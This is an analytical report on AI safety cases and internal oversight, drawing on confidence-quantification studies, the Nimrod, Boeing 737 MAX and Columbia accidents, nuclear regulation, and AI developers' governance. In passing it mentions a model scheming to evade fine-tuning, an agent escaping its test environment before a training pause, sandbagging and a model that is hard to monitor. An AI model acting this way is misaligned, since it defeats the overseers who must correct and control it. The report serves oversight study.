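Some researchers try to quantify confidence in a safety case's argument instead of the risk from the model. If a weather forecaster predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times out of 20, then confidence in the forecast is 95%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the equivalent figure for part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

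Barrett and colleagues took the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This rests on three sub-claims: that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that the developer revises its safety case within five days, and that it takes the model offline within one more day. For illustration, they assigned these confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also put figures on four side-claims. Multiplying all these figures gave 20% confidence in the overall claim. A more cautious formula, which adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 100%, gave zero.

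To be 95% confident in this one claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. With 95% confidence in each part, it would have only 70% confidence in the claim. A full safety case has many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such high confidence in a statement like "executives will take the model offline within a day". The formulas also perversely lower a developer's score when it adds another claim to make its case more thorough.

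To get figures for each part, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had become known, the panel's probabilities were closer than the human forecasters' to how often events happened. The panel then estimated a 67% chance that developers would have reasons not to shut a model down, a 73% chance that attackers' own data would undermine the tests, and a 19% chance that a model would evade fine-tuning by scheming.

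Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with a typical spread of four to seven percentage points. This is evidence that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same blind spots whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The Metaculus results add little support for the 19% estimate, because nobody has a set of resolved questions about scheming models to check it against.

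Graydon and Holloway had already warned safety engineers about formulas of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA study of 12 proposed techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. Nine of the 12 techniques gave implausible results, and two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce.

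One technique based confidence in a system's safety partly on confidence that engineers had found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. In another technique, strong evidence about 20 hazards masked evidence that the safeguard against one more had failed, and the safety claim scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they merged most of the well-controlled hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. A company could therefore have raised its score by splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

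Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the two formulas that Barrett and colleagues used, no longer recommend them for general use because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. For instance, combining two kinds of test that address the same worry in different ways can raise confidence. Multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim is still right in some cases, arguably including Barrett and colleagues' example, where detection, revision and shutdown all have to happen in time.

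Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that reviewers should check an argument's logic before anyone calculates anything. A case would then fail at once if nobody believed its hazard list. This is a good answer to the counterexamples, provided the reviewers check the logic properly. But Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that different analysts get similar results with a method and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents, and the reply doesn't supply it. AI developers couldn't supply the accident data yet either.

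### What numbers can still do

Numbers can show which assumption matters most even when nobody trusts the total. In the misuse example, that was the share of harmful requests the safeguards let through, and in the reactor example it was the valve. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that does the same for doubt about the safety case itself:

*Risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)*

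Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million a year, and reviewers put *P*, the chance that the argument is right, at 99%. If the argument is wrong, they think the risk could be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the safeguards until the safety case's estimate fell to one in ten million would lower the overall risk only to about ten in a million, while halving the doubt about the argument would lower it to about six in a million. The inputs are guesses, but over a wide range of guesses the developer would do better to spend money on checking the argument than on improving the safeguards.

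Stating a risk as a number also exposes disagreements that words hide. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which officials understood "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on low risk estimates while engineers worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. A number is most dangerous when it displaces a specific worry like the engineers', so a safety case that includes one should present the defeaters next to it.

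When the evidence can't support a strict target, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict one, at least early in a system's life, and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. A developer could do something similar with a limited release. If 1,000 trial users each run a model ten times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten failures a day, compared with 10,000 for a million users. A month without failures would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000. This approach works for failures that a company can tolerate, such as a wrong answer about a train time, but not for catastrophes, because nobody can allow even one to happen to measure how often they occur.

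ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, allows nuclear inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Both conditions hold for a model with dangerous abilities. An inspector of AI companies could ask what the model would be able to reach and damage if every estimate of its behaviour were wrong, and have the developer restrict the model's access until the possible damage was tolerable.

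## Do safety cases make systems safer, and how do they go wrong?

Nobody has measured the effects of safety cases well enough to say whether they prevent accidents. How they fail is much clearer, largely because of an inquiry into a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in 2006, the year after the Ministry of Defence finished the aircraft's safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in the lower fuselage, which the crew could not reach and which had no automatic system to put out a fire. The aircraft exploded and all 14 people aboard died. Most likely, fuel overflowed during refuelling and ran onto a hot-air duct that could reach about 400 degrees. The makers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air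 system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years before work on the safety case began.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Three organisations had produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

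BAE Systems had listed a fire caused by the hot duct as Hazard H73 but left the entry "Open" and "Unclassified", so nobody had properly assessed the hazard or decided what to do about it. Overall, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave's review, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

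The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. Haddon-Cave later said that the handover and signing took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks, so the people who flew and repaired them might have objected, but nobody at their base had helped write the safety case and few knew it existed. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

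Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. In his view, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is fairly convincing because the hazard was already on the list, though such claims are easy to make in hindsight. BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for its failings in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published.

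Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. Auditors then checked the process of writing the case instead of its content. He called the result "paper safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the same problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

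Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher's shop that caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Inspectors missed both the physically impossible cooling speed for meat in the butcher's written hazard analysis and the omission of bought-in products, which were the source of the outbreak.

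### The search for confirming evidence

A safety case requires engineers to argue that their own system is safe. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds, and her main paper on the subject is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. He complained that the writers of a safety case argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

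The bias may also affect the regulator. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a regulator who reads a company's case will adopt the company's way of thinking instead of acting as the company's opponent. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the same bias didn't badly affect civil aviation, where company employees make some of the regulator's findings. His question is a fair challenge to the view that only safety cases have this problem, because any system in which a company assembles the evidence about its own product is open to the same bias.

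Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, starting while they can still change the design. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. At an AI company, one such command is the order to pause a training run. If staff have 30 minutes to investigate an alert and an agent needs only ten to get out of its test environment, the order comes too late. An engineer looking for ways the pause could fail would probably find this problem sooner than one collecting evidence that the monitoring works.

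Her method is compatible with safety cases, since a developer could use it to find the hazards that a safety case has to address. But using it wouldn't remove the developer's motive to find nothing wrong. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

### Bad arguments

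The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main new feature of assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as arguments about security, because standards usually specify only the evidence. If the argument is faulty, a safety case loses most of its advantage over a standard.

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on real safety cases. It includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake by arguing that no universal jailbreak exists because its red team didn't find one, even though the red team may have stopped too early.

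Other bad arguments come from commercial pressure. Haddon-Cave recommends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that describes seven traps. In the "apologetic safety case", the writer argues that a known flaw doesn't matter, to avoid an expensive redesign. In another trap, the writer uses a diagram to claim that the company has dealt acceptably with every hazard, and refers the reader to a hazard log which shows that the hazards are not fully resolved. In the Nimrod case, a reader who checked the log would have found hazard H73.

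Diagrams and long reports can make a weak safety case look strong. Haddon-Cave has seen Goal Structuring Notation charts several yards long, and warns of the "false comfort in complexity". He also thinks some companies wrote long reports to justify their invoices and for the "thud factor". A developer can now have a language model draft a report of that length in minutes, so length should reassure a reviewer even less.

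### Evidence that they work

Safety cases have been compulsory for every British offshore oil installation since late 1995, and no British platform has suffered a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since then. This is weak evidence that safety cases prevent disasters, because such disasters were rare before the regulations too. If one would happen every 20 years on average without safety cases, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would still be about 22%.

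Smaller accidents are more frequent and could provide better evidence, but HSE began its detailed record of oil and gas leaks only in October 1992, so it has no comparable earlier figures. Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991, and operators were fitting better emergency valves and changing their permit systems in the same period.

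NASA commissioned two studies of the wider evidence. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, described twelve uses of assurance cases in several industries. Two years later, in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, they identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and make certification more efficient. But the evidence came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews with practitioners about their own work. Many practitioners are positive about safety cases, but those who have spent years writing them are unlikely to be neutral.

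That assessment of the NASA work comes from Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020). Their paper, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, concludes that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three worked at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that companies only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also note that hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it. They ask whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, for example on following detailed industry-specific standards, which some engineers prefer.

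Researchers have rarely measured the benefits of safety cases. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), who tested an assurance case with the particle physics laboratory CERN, say this is because most safety cases are confidential, so outsiders can't compare good ones with bad ones. Researchers also can't easily run a controlled trial, because no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice. The effect of a safety case probably also depends on the people involved. Engineers may write a better one if they expect a regulator to read it closely, and designers may ignore the flaws it reveals if they don't respect its author.

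Habli and colleagues outline a study that could separate some of these effects by comparing aviation software projects that use a safety case, a detailed hazard log or the paperwork of the usual software standard. Researchers would survey, interview and observe the engineers to assess how well they understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues think it plausible that a clearer argument would make little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. This fits a rule of thumb in British defence guidance that more argument, evidence and independent checking are needed as the problem and the solution become less familiar, and with a frontier model both are unfamiliar.

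An AI developer couldn't wait five years, because it would have replaced the model several times by then. But it could run the first half of the study much sooner, for example by planting known flaws in several test environments, having one team write a safety case and another complete a hazard log, and seeing which team found more flaws. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues shows that AI researchers can run this kind of test. The test would measure whether safety cases help people find problems, but not whether the company then fixes them.

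### What became of the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

Feakins and colleagues say that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and criticise AI researchers for reviving them. The ministry's own replies are more favourable, accepting 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. It rejected the new name, "risk case", because it thought the change would cause confusion. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the External Audit Panel's check on the military air safety regulator created in 2010, shows that the ministry accepted most of the substance. The ministry also agreed to adopt his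 definition for aircraft, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", but its general standard still had the older "structured argument" definition in 2023.

The ministry did change one important part of the plan. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but the ministry gave ownership to the duty holders and had the regulator audit them. This was probably an improvement, since a regulator that owned the case would have been auditing its own work.

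It is harder to say whether the reforms produced better safety cases. In 2012, the panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter. It could confirm that the ministry had written new rules, but Haddon-Cave had complained about this kind of audit.

The term "risk case" has also caused confusion because it has been used in two ways. Clymer and colleagues recommended that AI regulators read risk cases alongside safety cases, meaning opposing documents that argue the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases, which is true of Haddon-Cave's version but not of Clymer's. The ministry's decision about the name doesn't affect whether an opposing case is a good idea.

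### Recorded doubts and opposing cases

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, the writer records an answer next to each defeater, or doubt about the case. Some doubts have no full answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system designed to survive two faults on a mission. A third fault might still occur, so the writer estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be. Someone must then consciously decide whether to accept the risk and record that decision in the case.

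Under Assurance 2.0, the Nimrod project team could not have rated H73 "Tolerable" without giving a reason that others could challenge. But the people who signed the Nimrod case didn't read the entry in which BAE Systems had recorded that the fatal hazard was open. A developer that adopts the method therefore also needs a rule against approving a case while a serious defeater is unanswered. Bloomfield and Rushby have built prototype software for Assurance 2.0, but the prototype doesn't show that the method reduces accidents.

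An opposing case deals more directly with confirmation bias because it assigns someone to show that the system is dangerous. OpenAI's training guidelines include a version of this, the dissent report. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often a second team finds flaws that the first one missed. It would presumably work badly if the second team saw only the evidence that the first had chosen, or if its members stopped trying after losing a few arguments. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent view of the Nimrod case, but it failed in a more basic way than either of these.

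### Two objections from AI researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks safety cases would harm a company's own thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. They think his criticism applies to the way AI researchers have used the idea, and that safety engineers have long had the same worry about paper safety.

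The Nimrod gives some support to both sides. Its safety case misled the people who relied on it, as Greenblatt would expect. But the armed forces already had evidence of leaking fuel and a burst duct, and needed somebody to work out what it meant for the rest of the fleet, which collecting more evidence wouldn't have done. A developer could partly address Greenblatt's objection by having staff estimate how dangerous a model is before anyone writes an argument for using it. That would make it harder for them to adjust the estimate to suit the conclusion.

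Bowen and colleagues, citing British defence rules from 1997, object instead that evaluations would need to confirm only "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". A developer might show that a model is safe with its safeguards on and never test it with them off. If the safeguards later failed, nobody would know how much harm the model could do.

Feakins and colleagues call Bowen and colleagues' criticism a straw man. The ministry expects duty holders to keep reassessing equipment until they retire it, and safety engineers have criticised "shelf-ware", their name for a case that nobody opens again, since at least 2008. Feakins and colleagues are right about what good practice requires, but engineers complained about shelf-ware because companies were producing it, and Haddon-Cave found the same thing in the armed forces in 2009. The danger that Bowen and colleagues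 describe is therefore real, even if they misread the rules. A company that has stopped testing is unlikely to find the new problems that would trigger a plan to pause training, such as the one OpenAI asks for.

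## Can a company review its own safety case independently?

A company's own reviewers know the system and see the evidence before anyone outside does, but they also rely on the company for pay and promotion. Nuclear operators, Boeing and NASA have all tried to protect internal reviewers from pressure. These protections have worked best where an outside regulator inspects the reviewers and has its own power to stop the work. AI developers have appointed safety officers, advisory groups and board committees, but no government inspector yet checks them as closely as nuclear inspectors check an operator's internal reviewers.

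### The internal regulator on a nuclear site

Condition 13 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer safety questions to it. The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting, including someone independent of the operator's business. The committee can only advise, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR, the nuclear regulator, and give reasons.

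ONR also normally expects an operator to have an internal regulator, a unit that inspects and challenges the company's safety work and reports outside the production management chain. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) tells inspectors what to look for. It is guidance, not law, so an operator may choose another arrangement if it can show that the arrangement does the same job.

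The guide defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. A reviewer should have no line management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea. By that standard, a researcher who helped design a model's safeguards couldn't review them, even after moving to another team.

ONR also separates advice from challenge. An adviser helps a manager reach a good decision and may have a stake in the result, whereas a challenger makes the manager justify the decision. Inspectors look for a clear division between the two roles, with separate teams if necessary. An AI safety team that builds a monitoring system and then judges whether it is good enough does both jobs.

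The internal regulator should report to the most senior nuclear safety director and have access to the board through that person. It should be free to examine anything that affects nuclear safety, and its inspections may be unannounced. Managers who receive a letter of concern from it should reply formally and, if they decide not to act, record why. Under this rule, managers at OpenAI who received such a letter about the agents' message board would have had to record why they did not act.

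The unit can advise managers to halt an activity, but the managers decide whether to do so. The exception is at hold points, such as the start-up of new equipment, where the operator can't proceed until the unit agrees.

None of this helps much if people are afraid to speak, so ONR asks inspectors to look for a "challenge culture", in which staff expect to question decisions and managers support those who do. Culture is harder to inspect than an organisation chart, and a company can easily describe itself as open. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* therefore lists nine warning flags for inspectors to record, including overconfidence, compromised decision-making and poorly managed change.

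### One safety case, from author to regulator

In March 2018, EDF Energy found about 370 cracks in the graphite bricks of a reactor core at Hunterston B in Scotland, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. The company kept the reactor shut while it prepared a new case for running with more cracks. The table shows how a submission of this kind moves through the British system.

| Who | What they do | Can they stop the restart? |
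|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the new case and submits it for review | Yes, by not submitting it |
| Peer reviewer | Examines the argument and evidence, having had no part in writing them | Can delay it by sending the case back with objections |
| Nuclear safety committee | Advises the operator whether to go ahead | No, but the operator must tell ONR if it rejects the advice |
| ONR | Has its own specialists examine the case, concentrating on the parts that matter most | Yes, by law |
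| Internal regulator | Checks that the plant is ready to return to service | Yes, if the restart is a hold point |

ONR can also order an operator to shut down a plant that is already running. At Hunterston, it agreed to the restart in August 2020, nearly two and a half years after the reactor stopped. EDF was losing money the whole time, so the system can evidently withstand commercial pressure. The internal reviewers' contribution is harder to judge, because they knew ONR would read the case after them and might have been less firm otherwise.

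The outside regulator can also come to rely too heavily on the internal one. ONR says that when it is confident in an operator's internal challenge, it can send its own inspectors elsewhere. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but if an internal regulator gradually became more lenient, ONR would be paying less attention to that site as that happened. ONR's *Culture assessment report 2023* (2023) also found that ONR's drive to protect its reputation could make it risk averse and closed to challenge.

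### Boeing staff who made the regulator's findings

American aviation goes further than British nuclear power in letting companies check their own work. Through delegation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's staff make some of the regulator's findings, such as whether a component meets the rules. The FAA has done this for decades because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything itself. In 2014, Ladkin asked why delegation hadn't caused serious trouble, but it did within the next five years.

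The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. From 2009, it delegated to a unit within the company, and Boeing chose and managed the unit's members. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

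The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Those employees had access to the raw evidence, which an internal reviewer needs, but access clearly isn't enough.

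The committee also obtained Boeing's November 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many findings the pressure changed. But two years before the first crash, Boeing had evidence that some of the employees responsible for reporting problems worried about reporting pressure on themselves.

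Moving all the work back to the FAA wouldn't necessarily have solved this. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, including in a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cable from engine debris. Regulators can drift towards the interests of the firm they oversee, which is known as capture, and their specialists need protection too.

Congress changed the rules for delegating certification work in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individuals who make findings on its behalf and gives them advisers within the agency whom they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with these individuals can face penalties. The FAA must also examine the most important new safety features itself before it delegates work on them.

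The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. In three years, Congress and Boeing had improved the reporting line but had not fully protected the careers of the people in it. That protection is probably the hardest condition to meet, since an engineer passed over for a pay rise can seldom prove why.

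### NASA's technical authority

NASA is a government agency, so its reviewers face less pressure from profit, but they still face pressure from budgets and launch dates. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

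The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle's safety staff had depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and had been largely silent when it mattered. It proposed an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could allow a flight that did not meet a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

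Before the accident, worried engineers in effect had to show that the foam had made Columbia unsafe. If a separate body had been responsible for the requirement that foam must not strike the shuttle, the programme would instead have had to persuade that body before each flight that breaking the requirement was acceptable.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, but the original design lasted little more than a year. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved most of the authority to the directors of NASA's field centres, who also supply the engineers for its projects. The current version covers engineering, safety and astronauts' health. NASA still funds the people who hold it separately from the projects they check, and they can still take a disagreement up to the administrator. However, they have lost much of the power to stop work, because a project manager may proceed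 "at risk" while the disagreement is unresolved, provided that the next level of management knows.

The arrangement had a public test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, but the objection had reached the person making the decision, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk. Dissenting didn't end either man's career. O'Connor ran the safety office for another five years, and Scolese became NASA's most senior civil servant in 2007.

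In 2005, Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, and her colleagues simulated NASA's original independent technical authority for the agency. They warned that the authority's success could weaken it. After several years without an accident, managers may come to regard safety as solved and move money and good engineers elsewhere, leaving the remaining reviewers with less influence. An AI developer could reach this point faster, because its managers measure progress in months.

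### What AI developers have in place

AI developers' internal bodies have more power on paper than many internal regulators, but most are much closer to the people they are supposed to check.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence about a model and makes recommendations. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable circumstances would invalidate that justification. This documentation resembles the written reply that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants managers to give to a letter of concern, except that OpenAI has no duty to tell a regulator when it rejects the group's advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the group.

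The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the group. When OpenAI founded the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could attract scrutiny, since senior safety staff had just left and one had accused the company of neglecting safety. Altman left the committee that September. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a model's release.

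Neither the nuclear safety committee nor NASA's technical authority has an equivalent to this power to stop work. But it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because there was no release to halt. The September 2026 training guidelines partly fill the gap by giving the head of safety a veto over training runs. The head of safety is still a company executive, though, and someone who expects to lose their job for using a veto is unlikely to use it.

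In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, the role that oversees its safety framework. Kaplan had the knowledge and standing that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants in a reviewer, but he could hardly meet its definition of independence, because a chief science officer has a direct interest in the models. The internal team that reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report is closer to the nuclear model, especially because the company published the team's review.

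Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This makes them more independent of the company's profits than an ordinary board. But the trustees have little direct contact with the evidence about a particular model, and replacing the board would take too long to stop a dangerous training run. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

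The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus, and none of the other six companies scored above a D-plus. The grades are the judgement of a small panel, based on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The evidence was collected before the Hugging Face incident.

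Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a different body, an internal audit team, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). The team would assess whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board, as internal auditors do in banks. Without such a team, a board committee that meets a few times a year hears about safety mainly from the executives it oversees. Staff could also take concerns to the auditors without going through their managers. Audit can fail in the way seen in the Nimrod case, where people checked that the safety work existed without reading it. Auditors at an AI company would therefore need to read transcripts, rerun tests, and know enough to notice what was missing.

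The funding and staffing of these bodies are harder to see from outside and can change quickly. OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2024, and the next head left the role in 2025. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes the company as saying it had distributed the work across several teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later disbanded a seven-person team, created in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved its members elsewhere.

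OpenAI's reorganisations may have been harmless. Spreading safety specialists across a company can help, because they hear about problems sooner, but a specialist who joins a product team becomes an adviser and stops being an independent challenger. In Britain, Licence Condition 36 requires nuclear operators to control any reorganisation that may affect safety, and the regulator, ONR, applies this to the people who provide independent challenge. OpenAI didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that it could still challenge itself after reorganising.

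### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how much internal review depends on the reviewers' careers. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff at about the time it restarted training after its second pause. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a report, first published by *The Wall Street Journal* on 1 October, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

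All three had worked on the subjects of this dispute. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was lead author on the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming and had worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's safety case programme.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, it said the decision followed a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with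 several violations. It didn't specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They say that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood.

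Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access to the account for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. The letter says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny leaking information to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model was difficult to monitor.

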